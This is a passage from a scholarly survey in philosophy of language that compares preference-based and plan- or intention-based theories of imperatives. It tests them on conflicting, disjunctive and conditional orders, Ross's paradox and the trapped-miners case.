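Her effective preferences in the full sense are the maximal ones, those with nothing ranked above them. No maximal preference ranks above another, so by the consistency condition any two of them must be compatible. This explains the trouble with the rain, since each imperative commits the speaker to a maximal preference and she can't hold both.

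Effective preferences guide action over time. If someone's effective preference is to be at the airport at noon tomorrow, she has to set an alarm, get up when it rings and take the train if the bus would be too slow. Bratman says something very similar about intentions, although Condoravdi and Lauer reach this view by ranking preferences.

The theory also explains why we can't accuse someone of lying when they use an imperative. If A says, "I want you to give me an aspirin", B can reply that A is lying and doesn't want one. The same reply to "Give me an aspirin!" makes no sense. On Condoravdi and Lauer's account, the imperative means that the speaker is committed to the preference, and uttering it creates that commitment, so it can't be false. The speaker might not have the preference, but she is still committed to act as though she did.

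### How the hearer comes in

A speaker can express a preference without telling anyone to act. Condoravdi and Lauer therefore add a second part to the convention, which is that the speaker thinks it possible and desirable that nothing more will be needed from her. Without this condition, "Be at the airport at noon!" could be a promise to get the hearer there. The condition still allows the speaker to offer him a lift.

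They then derive the directive use from three assumptions about the situation:

1. The speaker won't bring the thing about herself.
2. She believes that it won't happen without her involvement unless the hearer effectively prefers it.
3. She commits herself to an effective preference only if she really has it.

Suppose the manager says, "Hold the shipment until Friday." By the third assumption, she effectively prefers that the assistant hold it. By the other two, she believes he will hold it only if he comes to effectively prefer doing so. She therefore reasons from her end to the means and prefers that he form that preference. If he recognises that she meant to convey this, she has directed him to hold the shipment.

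The conclusion is about what the manager prefers, even though the assistant's preference is part of it. An obligation arises only if the situation also gives her authority. In their 2009 talk, Condoravdi and Lauer work this out for a mother who says to her child, "I want you to clean your room before playing." The child must not already know that she wants this, it must still be open whether the room will be cleaned, and the child must be able to make sure it is. If everyone also takes it for granted that the child is obliged to do what the mother wants in such matters, it follows that the child is obliged to clean the room. If she had said only that she wanted the room clean by the time she got back, the child could meet the obligation by persuading a little brother to clean it.

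Condoravdi and Lauer claim as an advantage of their account that an imperative doesn't automatically commit the hearer. They object that on Portner's To-Do List account, someone who hears "Have a drink!" would be committed to drinking. Portner's defenders can reply that the imperative only proposes an addition to the list, which the hearer may decline. Condoravdi and Lauer answer that this doesn't help with advice, because a person can accept advice without being committed to act on it. That is a fair point, but it depends on what "accept" means. Someone who agrees that the train is the best way to San Francisco has accepted the advice as good, but may not have decided to follow it.

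### Whether wishes show what imperatives mean

Condoravdi and Lauer conclude that imperatives conventionally express what the speaker wants, but not an attempt to get the hearer to act. Their argument rests largely on wishes. "Leave!" normally conveys both that the speaker wants the hearer to leave and that he is to do something about it. If both effects were part of the meaning of imperatives, both should be present whenever people use them. But someone who says "Get well soon!" wants the hearer to recover without trying to get him to act, and someone who mutters "Please, don't rain!" or thinks "Be blond!" on the way to a blind date may have no hearer.

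A speaker can't deny the preference even when she is advising a stranger. This case seems to threaten the conclusion because she may not care whether the stranger ever arrives. If the stranger asks how to get into a building, she can say that the only way is through a certain door but that she doesn't want the stranger to use it. She can't say, "I don't want you to but just go through this door."

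Harris objects that most imperatives can't express mere wishes. We say "Get well soon!" to a sick friend, but we don't say "Get tenure!" or "Win the lottery!" simply to wish someone luck. He infers that the exceptions are idiosyncratic and show little about what imperatives in general mean.

Condoravdi and Lauer have a reply to part of this. On their theory, an imperative can express a mere wish only if the outcome isn't up to the hearer and the wish doesn't conflict with any of the speaker's other maximal preferences. This explains why the second half of "Have a good trip and get a lot of work done on the train!" sounds like an exhortation. Getting tenure is partly up to the candidate, so "Get tenure!" should sound like one too. Harris's second example, "Win the lottery!", is stronger, because winning isn't up to someone who has bought a ticket, and so their conditions seem to allow the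 sentence as a wish.

They also mention that Greek doesn't allow imperatives to express wishes, and take such variation between languages to show that wish uses derive from what imperatives mean. The variation could equally support Harris. Greek speakers still use imperatives to tell people what to do, so the capacity to express a wish can't follow from what imperatives have in common across languages. At most, the wishes show that English imperatives can express a preference without directing anyone, not that an imperative that does direct someone aims at a preference rather than an intention.

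### From wanting to intending

A preference theory of the speaker can still lead to a plan. Asher and Lascarides, in *Intentions and Information in Discourse*, give rules that a listener can use to work out what a speaker intends. These are default rules, which hold normally but give way to more specific information, much as we infer that a bird can fly until we learn that it is a penguin. Three of them matter here:

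1. *Sincere Ordering.* If someone orders a thing, then normally she wants it.
2. *Wanting and Doing.* If she wants it and doesn't believe it impossible, then normally she intends to bring it about, either by doing it herself or by getting someone else to do it.
3. *Plan Apprehension.* If she intends one action and says that it will make another possible, then normally she intends to do the first and then the second.

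Their example comes from the computer scientists Johanna Moore and Martha Pollack. A speaker says, "Let's go home by 5," and adds that they can then get to the hardware store before it closes, and that this way they can finish the bookshelves tonight. The listener infers by Sincere Ordering that she wants to go home by five. He has no reason to think that she considers this impossible, so he infers by Wanting and Doing that she intends it. He then infers by Plan Apprehension that she intends to go home and visit the store, and by applying it again, that she also intends to finish the bookshelves.

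The listener now knows enough to give a helpful answer, such as "We don't need to go to the store, because I've borrowed a saw from Jane." To say this, he must have worked out that she wanted to go to the store to buy a saw, though she never mentioned one. He could not have worked that out from just a preference for going home by five.

The weakest step is Wanting and Doing, because people want many things that they consider possible but do not intend to bring about. The assistant wants to ship today and could easily do so, which under this rule is enough to infer that he intends to. His agreement to wait is presumably the kind of specific information that should override the default, but Asher and Lascarides give no rule for that. They explain how an agent drops completed steps from a plan, but say it is too early to speculate about how people revise their intentions in conversation more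 generally.

The plan in the bookshelf example belongs to the speaker. This is easy to miss with "Let's", because her plan already includes the listener and he seems happy to go along with it. When the manager says "Hold the shipment", the assistant can infer from the same rules that she wants him to hold it and intends to get him to do so, but no one can infer from them what he now wants or intends.

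### From the manager's preference to the assistant's

The manager and the assistant share the ranking in Starr's theory, while the preference in Condoravdi and Lauer's theory and the want in Asher and Lascarides's rules belong to the manager. To explain why the shipment stays in the warehouse, each theory needs a further step that links the ranking, preference or want to what the assistant does.

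Condoravdi and Lauer's principle of default cooperation doesn't explain why the assistant would rank his manager's goal of holding the shipment above his own preference for sending it today. They use the principle to explain how a stranger can give directions with an imperative. They suggest that if another person has a goal that is under discussion, we add it by default to our own effective preferences, but don't rank it above anything we already prefer. This works for the stranger, who doesn't mind whether the other person gets to San Francisco. But the assistant can't both hold the shipment and send it today. The consistency condition requires him to rank one above the other, and the principle doesn't let him put the manager's goal on top, so default cooperation alone would lead him to ship.

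The manager's authority has to make the difference. Obligations are among the sources of an agent's effective preferences, and if the assistant ranks his obligation to her above his wish to ship, holding can become a maximal preference while the wish stays in his preference structure at a lower rank. Condoravdi and Lauer describe something similar in speakers who give way. Someone who says, "OK, go to Paris then since you want it so much!" now effectively prefers that the other person go, but may still wish that he wouldn't. They don't extend this to hearers who give way to an order. But under their first definition, which they replaced because it didn't fit imperatives that express wishes, an imperative commits the speaker to preferring that the hearer form an effective preference of his own. For orders, that is the preference theorist's closest counterpart to Harris's claim that the speaker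 wants the hearer to form an intention.

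## What conflicting, conditional and either-or instructions show

Both groups of theories can easily represent a simple order such as "Hold the shipment", so such orders don't help decide between them. Linguists and philosophers therefore argue mostly about harder cases, in which instructions conflict, offer a choice or apply only under some condition.

### Impossible orders

In one of Starr's examples, a sergeant tells a marine, "Clean that latrine!" and then, "Don't clean that latrine!" The sergeant has made a mistake unless he changed his mind in between. If the marine accepts both orders, the results are the same as for the conflicting orders about the shipment. In Veltman's model, the marine ends up with the absurd plan, which has no lists, and in Starr's, he ends up with a cycle of preferences.

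Starr asks what is irrational about the marine on Veltman's account. If an empty plan describes someone with no intentions, it isn't clear that he is doing anything wrong. Part of the answer is that someone with no intentions has the minimal plan, not the absurd one. But the question has some force, because the absurd plan leaves out most of the marine's state of mind. Suppose the sergeant had also told him to polish his boots. The conflict over the latrine eliminates the lists that included the boots, and any other conflict would have produced the same absurd plan. In Starr's model, the ranking of polished boots above unpolished ones remains alongside the cycle. This is closer to a real marine's state of mind, since he still knows that he should polish his boots and that the conflict is about the latrine.

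A plan theorist could get the same result by allowing inconsistent lists, and Portner's To-Do List keeps both entries. Starr objects that such a list, like a blank one, gives no ranking of worlds, and many conversations start with a blank list. But a list with two conflicting entries still differs from a blank one, so Portner can locate the fault in the list instead of the ranking. The example favours models that record which instructions conflict, whether as entries or as preferences.

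Conditional instructions can conflict in the same way. "If you've never been on latrine duty, clean that latrine!" clashes with "If you've never been on latrine duty, don't clean that latrine!", even though a marine who has been on latrine duty can't disobey either order. Charlow uses a similar pair to argue against the philosopher Peter Vranas, with one imperative to shut the window if you turn the air conditioning on and another not to shut it if you do. Vranas holds that two imperatives are consistent if it is possible to violate neither, and you violate neither of these if you leave the air conditioning off. Charlow replies that no argument could persuade him that they are consistent.

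In Starr's model, "If A, do B" adds a pair that ranks the worlds where A and B are both true above those where A is true and B is false. The sergeant's conditional orders therefore produce a cycle among the worlds where the marine has never been on latrine duty and leave the other worlds unranked. Harris represents such orders as conditional intentions, which commit an agent to act only if he thinks the condition holds. For example, it would be irrational for someone to intend both to watch the World Cup final at the Churchill Pub if England is playing and to avoid the pub if England is playing.

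In a cognitive model, an agent has a conditional intention if he has the plain intention after we discard just enough of his options for him to believe the condition. By this definition, an agent with no option in which the condition holds has every intention conditional on it, including contradictory ones. Harris says his definitions rule out such a contradictory pair, but he would need to add that the condition holds in at least one of the agent's options.

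Other orders are impossible because of the facts, such as "Unicorns don't exist. Bring me a unicorn!" Starr explains the fault with a rule against ranking the impossible above anything, and Harris with a rule against intending what one believes won't happen. Portner's and Charlow's theories don't immediately explain it, because a To-Do List or plan can contain an action the agent knows is impossible. But Starr notes that the hyperplan version of Charlow's theory could explain it. A hyperplan selects from the worlds still considered possible, and if none of them contains a unicorn, it has nothing to select. To explain the example, a theory must link what the parties believe to what they are to do, and a theory based on plans can do this as well as one based on preferences.

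### A choice of chores

A child whose father says, "Take out the trash or wash the dishes!" may do either. If Starr simply added a preference for each chore, the child would have to do both. Starr therefore replaces the single preference relation with a preference state, a set of preference relations that compete to guide the agent. A simple instruction changes every relation in the set. "Or" makes two copies of the set, applies one of the two instructions to each copy and combines the results. The child then has one relation that favours taking out the trash and another that favours washing the dishes. Starr interprets this as indecision rather than uncertainty about which chore the father meant, because the child can choose which relation to act on.

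The child then finds the bin empty. Starr gives two conflicting explanations of what happens next. In his informal explanation, the first relation now ranks something impossible above everything else. A rational child can't stay undecided between an irrational relation and a rational one, so only the relation that favors washing the dishes remains. But in the formal definitions, new information deletes any pair whose higher-ranked half has become impossible. This deletes the pair about the trash, but the relation survives because it still contains the pair that records the live worlds. The child is therefore undecided between washing the dishes and having nothing in particular to do. Starr lists "Wash the dishes" among the consequences of his definitions, but he needs a further rule to derive it, perhaps one that removes a relation once it has lost the preference that "or" gave it.

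Harris represents such a choice as a disjunctive intention, an idea he takes from the philosopher Richard Holton. In Holton's version of Bratman's story of the fallen tree, you could try to move the tree with a crowbar, a chainsaw, or a rope attached to your car, but you aren't sure that any of these will work. You load the tools into a wheelbarrow without deciding which to try first. You intend to move the tree in one of the three ways, but you don't fully intend any one of them. Holton calls your attitude to each a partial intention.

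In a cognitive model, the top-ranked options of someone with a disjunctive intention divide into groups, one for each alternative. The child takes out the trash in some of these options and washes the dishes in all the others. Harris doesn't discuss the empty bin, but his model can give the right result if the child already has an option for that case. Veltman's full model gives that result without any addition. In every possible future, the child carries out one of his lists, so once he rules out the futures in which he takes out the trash, he washes the dishes in all that remain.

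Some plan theories do worse with "or". Portner proposed in 2012 that "or" puts both actions on the To-Do List, assuming that they exclude each other and the hearer will have to drop one. Starr points out that a child told "Take out the trash or wash the dishes, or do both!" would then have to do both chores. Charlow defines "or" using "and" and "not". Harris objects that a plan would then satisfy the instruction only if it already required taking out the trash or required washing the dishes, which leaves out a child who hasn't decided which to do. A good model has to represent the two alternatives side by side, as Veltman's lists, Harris's options and Starr's relations all do.

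### Posting letters and offering drinks

In 1941, the Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that "Post the letter" doesn't seem to imply "Post the letter or burn it." The same inference is valid for statements: if you posted the letter, then you posted it or burned it, though saying so would be odd. The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that the inference between orders is also valid and merely odd. With statements, we can show that the oddness is pragmatic. Someone who says "A or B" normally suggests that she doesn't know which is true, but she can cancel that suggestion. In the philosopher Paul Grice's example, someone announces that the prize is in the garden or the attic, then adds that she knows which because she hid it.

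Starr argues that Hare's reply fails if orders don't represent facts. A defender of Hare needs a principle that speakers should be as specific as they can, and must explain what makes one order more accurate than another. The natural measure of accuracy is whether an order matches what the hearer has to do. But "Post it" requires posting and "Post it or burn it" doesn't, so the inference from the first to the second fails by that measure.

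In Starr's model, one sentence follows from another only if accepting it after the other would change nothing. "Post it or burn it" doesn't follow from "Post it", because accepting it adds a second relation to the preference state. Starr concedes that this doesn't quite match the intuitive explanation, which is that the second order permits burning the letter. The mismatch is larger than it looks, because the first order has already changed the relation that "or" copies, so the new relation favours posting the letter as well as burning it. If the hearer can't do both, that relation is irrational and doesn't permit him to burn the letter.

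Harris explains Ross's puzzle by saying that someone who intends to post the letter has no reason to become undecided between posting and burning it. His explanation relies on "or" meaning, in part, that both alternatives are live. He applies the same meaning to statements, so someone who is sure that the Mets will win the World Series doesn't count as accepting "The Mets or the Yankees will win." That is a serious drawback, and Harris admits that the view is controversial. He also offers a version without the requirement, which would leave the puzzle for pragmatics to explain.

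Veltman's update rules and test for acceptance allow the inference from "post the letter" to "post the letter or burn it". Suppose the hearer's plan contains a single list with "post the letter" on it. The instruction to post or burn the letter produces that list and a second one with both actions. Veltman's rules discard the second list because it contains everything on the first. The instruction therefore leaves the plan unchanged, which by his test means the hearer had already accepted it. Since one plan theory blocks the inference and another allows it, the puzzle is evidence about "or" and not about whether instructions change plans or preferences.

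A guest who is offered a choice with "Have some tea or have some coffee" can infer "Have some tea" if that means she may have tea, but not if it orders her to. Harris calls these the weak and strong uses of the imperative. "Take a seat" is normally weak when a host says it to a guest and strong when an interrogator says it to a suspect, and adding "or not, it's up to you" makes it weak. On his account, a weak imperative expresses a partial intention. An agent has a partial intention to do something if she would do it on some but not all of her top-ranked options. A guest with a disjunctive intention to have tea or coffee has a partial intention to have each, so both permissions follow.

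Starr's model can give much the same result. An alternative is a good choice in a preference state if it is a good choice in any of that state's relations, so tea and coffee both qualify. He has no separate rule for permissions but could presumably define one from this definition.

### Lists, rankings and fallbacks

A man with a tree across his driveway might hear, "Move the tree yourself. If you can't, hire an arborist." Harris's ranked options already cover this case, and Starr's model can handle it too. The second instruction adds a pair that ranks hiring above not hiring, but only among worlds where the man can't move the tree. A pair gives him a good choice only if it covers all the live worlds, so the second pair has no effect at first. When he learns he can't move the tree, the first instruction's pair disappears, the second covers all the remaining worlds, and hiring an arborist becomes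 a good choice.

The two models agree here because lists and rankings largely translate into each other. Portner's To-Do List ranks worlds the same way a plan does on Charlow's theory. If a child's list includes taking out the trash and washing the dishes, doing both ranks above doing only one, which ranks above doing neither.

We can also go from a ranking to a list. Start with any ranking of worlds by "at least as good as", provided that every world is at least as good as itself and that the relation carries over from one step to the next. For each world *w*, put an item on the list that a world satisfies if it is at least as good as *w*. The list then gives back the ranking:

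*v is at least as good as w ⟺ v satisfies every item that w satisfies*

From left to right, if *v* is at least as good as *w*, it is also at least as good as anything *w* matches or beats. From right to left, *w* satisfies its own item, so *v* must satisfy that item too. Evidence about how an agent ranks worlds therefore can't show that the agent has preferences but no list. However, the items may be very unlike anything a speaker would say, and an agent could have them without having accepted them as separate instructions.

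Each translation loses information. Adding "do both chores" as a third item to the child's list wouldn't change the ranking, so we can't recover the original list from the ranking. Conflicts also disappear, because a list that includes both cleaning the latrine and not cleaning it ranks neither course above the other. Nor can any list produce a cycle, because a child can't complete both strictly more and strictly fewer items in one world than in another. To preserve a conflict, we have to turn each entry into one of Starr's pairs, which ranks doing the thing above not doing it. Each list then becomes a preference relation, and a plan with two lists becomes a preference state with two relations.

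The loss is greater if we keep only the best choices, because fallback options rank below them. The best choice for the man with the tree is to move it himself. Once he finds that he can't, a record of only that choice leaves him with nothing further to do, whereas the full ranking still puts hiring an arborist above leaving the tree where it is. Harris's intention state has the same limitation, which is why he adds ranked options. Veltman's basic lists can't represent a fallback either. If "hire an arborist" goes on the same list as "move the tree", the man has to do both. If it goes on a separate list, he may hire someone without trying to move the tree.

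Charlow gives an example in which the fallback applies after disobedience: "Don't rob Jones. If you rob Jones, do it gently." If we treat the second sentence as an order to make it true that, if you rob Jones, you do it gently, then anyone who doesn't rob Jones complies with it, and it adds nothing to what the first sentence requires. Charlow rightly objects that it isn't redundant advice. But even this crude treatment keeps the fallback if we put both orders on a To-Do List and look below the best worlds in the ranking, because a gentle robbery ranks above a rough one.

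### The trapped miners

Fallbacks require a ranking, but not necessarily one of outcomes by preference. The philosophers Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discuss a case that shows the difference. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft, which would send all the water into the other.

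| What the rescuers do | If the miners are in A | If the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | All ten live | All ten die |
| Block B | All ten die | All ten live |
| Block neither | Nine live | Nine live |

It seems right to tell them, "If the miners are in A, block A. If they're in B, block B. But block neither, since we don't know." In Charlow's everyday version, you should take the umbrella and leave the sunglasses if it rains, and do the opposite if it doesn't, but you don't know whether it will rain, so you should take both.

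No fixed ranking of worlds can satisfy all three instructions to the rescuers, if each means that they do as instructed in the best worlds where its condition holds:

1. In the best worlds where the miners are in A, the rescuers block A.
2. In the best worlds where the miners are in B, the rescuers block B.
3. The miners are in A or B in every world, so the best worlds of all must come from these two groups.
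4. The rescuers therefore block a shaft in all the best worlds, and the ranking can't require them to block neither.

This argument works the same way whether the ranking comes from a plan or from preferences. The argument applies to the rule for conditionals that Charlow borrows from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, which he uses for simplicity although he considers it inadequate. One could try to avoid the argument's conclusion by reading "if they're in A" as "if they're in A and you know it", which would add a third group of worlds in which the rescuers don't know. But Charlow denies that such conditionals contain a hidden reference to anyone's knowledge.

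Starr doesn't discuss the miners, but his rules get the case half right. The two conditional instructions have no effect until the rescuers know more, so for now blocking neither is the good choice. Suppose they then learn that the miners are in A. The pair for "Block A" now covers all the live worlds, but the pair for "Block neither" is still there, and the two form a cycle. The rescuers are stuck at the moment when they should know what to do. (Read strictly, his definition of rational preferences rules out even the first two instructions on their own. Their two pairs together cover all the live worlds, but neither does so alone, so that part of the relation has no good choice. This is presumably an oversight.)

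In Harris's model, the top-ranked option can be to block neither shaft while the miners' location is unknown. Below it are two back-up options, blocking A if the miners turn out to be in A and blocking B if they turn out to be in B. When the rescuers learn that the miners are in A, they discard the options that don't fit this belief and intend to block A. Blocking A had ranked below blocking neither, even though it leads to a better outcome when the miners are in A. The ranking of options therefore depends on what the rescuers currently believe, and not only on how much they want each outcome.

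Other plan theories fail on this case. Veltman's full model assigns a separate plan to each way the world might be. If the conditional instructions change only the plans for worlds that fit their conditions, "Block neither" contradicts every one of those plans. Ordinary decision theory, however, handles the case using preferences. If the rescuers think each shaft equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so they should prefer to block neither. When they learn where the miners are, they recalculate. The case therefore counts against theories that store an instruction as a fixed ranking or a fixed list entry, and favours theories in which what the agent should do depends on what the agent knows.

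### Sentences that mix an instruction with a statement

Two people at a used-book sale have each found three books, but they can afford only five. One says, "Put back *Waverly* or I'll put back *Naked Lunch*. I don't care which." In Starr's model, her sentence produces two relations. One ranks putting back *Waverly* above keeping it, and the other contains only worlds in which she puts back *Naked Lunch*. She is neither ordering her partner to put back *Waverly* nor announcing that she will put back *Naked Lunch*.

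Starr uses such sentences to argue that the meaning of an imperative must itself be an update. Portner leaves the update to pragmatic rules, one for each kind of content. He could add a rule for pairs of contents to handle "I'll make the chile and you make the tortillas". But "or" has a different effect from "and", and speakers can nest them without limit. The rules would have to work out the effect of the whole sentence from the effects of its parts, which is what a theory of meaning does, so Starr sees no reason left to keep the update out of the meaning. He also cites Cheyenne, which marks imperatives with a suffix on the verb. In the Cheyenne for "I am going to sing and you dance", only the second verb has the suffix, so "and" seems to join a statement to a real imperative.

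Roberts replies that every acceptable example she knows of proposes a joint plan. The couple are deciding how to stay within their budget, and "I'll put back *Naked Lunch*" offers an alternative plan instead of asserting a fact. She adds that "and" and "or" often connect stretches of conversation larger than a sentence. In one of her examples, a person tells a roommate in several sentences how they will divide the shopping, sees that the roommate looks overwhelmed, and starts a new proposal with "Or stay home". The "or" connects two plans, and no rule for combining the parts of a sentence could explain it.

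Starr also gives the example "If Chris tries to leave, I'll distract him and you close the door!" He takes "if" to apply to both halves. Roberts thinks it applies only to the first half and that the hearer carries the condition over to the second, as people often do from one sentence to the next.

Harris agrees with Starr that these sentences join an imperative to a declarative, and he independently makes much the same observation about plans as Roberts. "Buy me a drink or the square root of 2 is greater than 1" and "Put back *Waverly* or I was putting back *Naked Lunch*" are both bizarre. The declarative half normally has to be about what someone will do. On his account, the two halves must answer the same question, and an imperative answers a question about what to do. An intention to put back *Waverly* and a belief that one's partner will put back *Naked Lunch* are alternative contributions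 to the plan to buy five books.

Starr's argument, if it succeeds, supports treating meanings as updates, but not specifically as updates to preferences. He shows how a To-Do List theory could do the same. It would represent the conversation as a set of pairs, each with its own shared information and To-Do List, and "or" would create a pair for each half of the sentence. The restriction to joint plans fits Harris's theory slightly better than Starr's, because a preference ranking doesn't explain why the declarative half has to be about future action. But Starr leaves such restrictions to a theory of coherent conversation, and Harris's explanation is also pragmatic.

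### When the sentence encodes neither

On Kaufmann's theory, "Leave!" expresses the same proposition as "You should leave." That proposition is true if the hearer leaves in all the best of the relevant worlds, and the context determines which worlds are relevant and how they are ranked. Unlike "should", the imperative also presupposes, for example, that the speaker has suitable authority and that it is open whether the hearer will leave. When the presuppositions hold, the parties adjust the ranking so that the proposition is true. The ranking can come from rules, wishes or plans, so the meaning of the imperative doesn't determine which of these changes.

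Starr objects that Kaufmann has to stipulate that the action is still possible, whereas he derives this from what makes preferences rational. He also argues that she can't explain the sentence about the books. The smallest adjustment that would make the sentence true is to make one half true, but a hearer who accepts it keeps both alternatives open. Roberts points to differences between imperatives and statements about what someone should or must do. You can say "Unfortunately, you must go to bed", but not "Unfortunately, go to bed!" Or suppose someone warns you that you shouldn't park in the dry cleaner's lot because you'll get a ticket, then says that a ticket doesn't matter when you're in a hurry. They can conclude, "So park in the dry cleaner's lot!", but "So you should park in the dry cleaner's lot" sounds wrong. These objections count against equating imperatives with such statements,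 but not against the idea that accepting an imperative adjusts a ranking.

The linguists Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou proposed an even weaker meaning for imperatives in 2017. Like Portner, they don't make directing part of the sentence's meaning, and they also deny that using an imperative always adds something to a To-Do List. In one example, someone asks whether he can open the window and is told, "Sure! Go ahead. Open it!" He already wanted to open it, and now he knows that nobody objects. In another, a speaker says, "Go left! Go right! I don't care," which is acceptable even though the two imperatives conflict as much as the sergeant's orders.

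Harris treats both as weak uses, which express partial intentions. Starr suspects that the second example shows something about conversation in general, because statements can work the same way. A detective whose officers disagree about which way a suspect ran can say, "He went left. He went right. I don't care, split up and find him!" If von Fintel and Iatridou are right, however, a change of plan or preference comes from the situation and not from the sentence. Which sentences sound right together would then be only indirect evidence of what the hearer's acceptance consists in.

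Of the eight examples, only the mixed sentences favour a side, and they favour plans only slightly. Ross's puzzle and the offer of drinks depend on what "or" means. A model based on either plans or preferences can handle the rest if it records conflicts, keeps alternatives and fallbacks, and lets what the agent is to do change with what the agent learns.

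## Whether preferences can do the work of intentions

Because most of the linguistic examples suit either answer, Harris looks for a difference in what rationality requires of us. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An argument that contains imperatives strikes us as good if anyone in the states of mind that its premises call for would be irrational not to be in the state that its conclusion calls for.
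2. The arguments that strike us as good match the requirements that rationality places on intentions.
3. Rationality doesn't place the same requirements on desires or preferences.
4. So imperatives call for intentions, not for desires or preferences.

In the scene at the bar, "So go to the bar!" is a good conclusion, whereas "So go to the beach!" would be baffling. Harris thinks this is because anyone who accepts the order for a drink and believes he must go to the bar to buy it would be irrational not to intend to go.

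He relies on the three requirements already built into his cognitive models: means-end coherence, consistency, and belief. The consistency requirement forbids intending two things if your beliefs rule out doing both, and the belief requirement forbids intending something if your beliefs rule out doing it.

### What the hearer at the bar has to intend

Harris presents the first premise as a psychological explanation of our judgements. He doesn't want it to replace the usual definition of a valid argument as one that preserves truth, partly because some valid arguments are too complicated for us to recognise. His explanation also covers arguments made up only of statements. If you believe *p*, believe that if *p* then *q*, and care whether *q*, it is irrational not to believe *q*.

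The hearer only has to avoid a certain combination of states, and he can do that without going to the bar, by giving up the intention to buy the drink. A speaker who says "So go to the bar!" is counting on him to keep that intention.

Means-end coherence also needs careful wording, or it will support bad arguments. Suppose there is a long queue at the bar. "Buy me a drink; you can't buy me one without missing the kick-off; so miss the kick-off!" is a bad argument, because missing the kick-off is a side effect of buying the drink, not a means to it. "Buy me a drink; you can't buy me one unless you're over eighteen; so be over eighteen!" is also bad, because the hearer can't change his age.

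The philosopher John Broome, in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, gives a version that excludes both. According to him, rationality requires you to intend *m* if you meet these conditions:

1. You intend *e*.
2. You believe that if *m* were not so, *e* would not be so because of that.
3. You believe that if you did not now intend *m*, *m* would not be so because of that.

In Broome's example, you intend to go to a conference and learn that you have to register in advance, so you should intend to register. Presumably you needn't if you believe your department will register you anyway. Missing the kick-off fails the second condition. If the hearer saw the kick-off, that would be because he hadn't queued for the drink, not the other way round. Being over eighteen fails the third condition.

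Harris probably means much the same when he writes of what someone must do "in order to" reach an end, but his cognitive models don't capture it. The hearer misses the kick-off in every world where he buys the drink, so if he intends to buy it in a model, he also intends to miss the kick-off in that model. Harris concedes that his models leave out the order of events and would need times to represent it. Adding times wouldn't help here, because the hearer misses the kick-off before he buys the drink.

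### Whether preferences meet the same requirements

A preference theorist can accept most of this and deny the third premise. Harris supports that premise partly with an example about breakfast. He might want a doughnut and also want something healthy, while believing that doughnuts are unhealthy. He would be better off without this conflict, but he isn't irrational unless he intends to have both.

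This is a good reason not to say that imperatives call for ordinary desires. Condoravdi and Lauer would agree. For much the same reason, they use effective preferences, which the agent has already ranked wherever they conflict. Starr's conditions on rational preferences also exclude the conflict. Suppose Harris prefers eating the doughnut to not eating it, and a healthy breakfast to an unhealthy one. If he eats the doughnut, he has the unhealthy breakfast, and if he has the healthy breakfast, he doesn't eat the doughnut. Either way he gets something he ranks lower, so he has no good choice and his preferences are irrational under Starr's conditions.

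| Requirement on intentions | Counterpart for effective preferences | Counterpart in Starr's model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Top-ranked preferences can't conflict | Good choices must exist and be able to come true together |
| Belief | A preference can't be for something impossible | Nothing impossible can rank above anything |
| Means-end coherence | None | The means to a good choice is also a good choice, on a broader definition |

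The entry on impossible preferences follows from Condoravdi and Lauer's consistency condition. If a group of preferences can't all come true, one of them must rank below another in the group. An impossible preference forms such a group by itself, so it would have to rank below itself, which no preference can do.

Condoravdi and Lauer's condition doesn't guarantee means-end coherence. If the hearer at the bar wants to stay in his seat, he has to rank staying there against buying the drink. But if he has no preference about going to the bar, his preferences are consistent even if he accepts the instruction and stays seated. Condoravdi and Lauer would presumably add a condition that effective preferences extend to the necessary means, because they expect such preferences to guide action over time.

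Starr's theory can do better with a broader definition of a good choice, which he introduces to explain why "Eat apples and bananas!" seems to imply "Eat apples!" On this definition, whatever follows from a good choice is also a good choice, unless it is already certain. Suppose the parties start with no other preferences. Once they accept "Buy me a drink" and the remark about the bar, buying is a good choice, and the hearer goes to the bar in every live world where he buys. Going is therefore a good choice too, and accepting "Go to the bar!" doesn't change what he can rationally choose. (Starr requires an argument to work from any starting point, which would take a small repair. If the hearer already prefers to bring his coat, the last instruction makes going to the bar with his coat a new good choice.)

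The broader definition also makes missing the kick-off a good choice, so Starr needs something like Broome's conditions as much as Harris does. The better preference theories therefore meet these three requirements nearly as well as intention theories do.

### Preferences about what we can't control

Harris's argument against preferences, as opposed to desires, is that it can be rational to prefer something you can't control, but never to intend it. For example, he would prefer that the sun not become a supernova next week, and he strongly prefers not to have nightmares about being unprepared to teach. This difference between preferring and intending would explain why it is odd to admit that someone can't help having nightmares and then tell him to stop.

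Harris treats this restriction as a consequence of the belief requirement, but it doesn't follow from the requirement as he states it. Someone who can't control his nightmares may still think he might sleep soundly tonight, so the requirement doesn't rule out his intending to. The cognitive models allow it too, because his intention state can consist entirely of nights without nightmares, all of which are in his belief state. Harris could plausibly reply that sleeping soundly by luck isn't something a person *does*, but he would then have to limit what counts as intended in his models to things the agent brings about.

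Starr could limit his alternatives in the same way. He says that his analysis doesn't depend on treating them as sets of worlds, and that they could be actions instead. If the alternatives are things the addressee brings about, then "Stop having nightmares!" requires the parties to prefer something that doesn't happen in any live world, and his rule against ranking the impossible above anything excludes that preference. This restriction need not be ad hoc, since Broome has to mention control explicitly even in a requirement on intentions.

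However, Starr wants one meaning to cover both orders and curses such as "Drop dead!", and the hearer of a curse isn't supposed to bring anything about. Under the restriction, Starr would have to treat curses and good wishes as exceptions, as Harris does.

Condoravdi and Lauer can't put the restriction into the meaning of imperatives, because they observe that people use imperatives as wishes precisely when the hearer can't affect the outcome. A parent can say "Don't have nightmares!" at bedtime, for example, so the sentence is odd only as an attempt to direct someone. They can explain that oddity without the restriction, because they hold that a speaker directs someone only if she believes that his preference would make a difference, and preferring not to have nightmares doesn't prevent them.

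With all these repairs, a preference has no unresolved conflicts, concerns only what the agent can bring about, and extends to the necessary means. Harris could fairly say that this is what he calls an intention. If the only question is which arguments containing imperatives sound good, I think he would be right, and it would matter little whether we said "preference" or "intention". But an intention is also supposed to settle what to do, and a preference ranking may not settle that.

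### Choosing between equally good options

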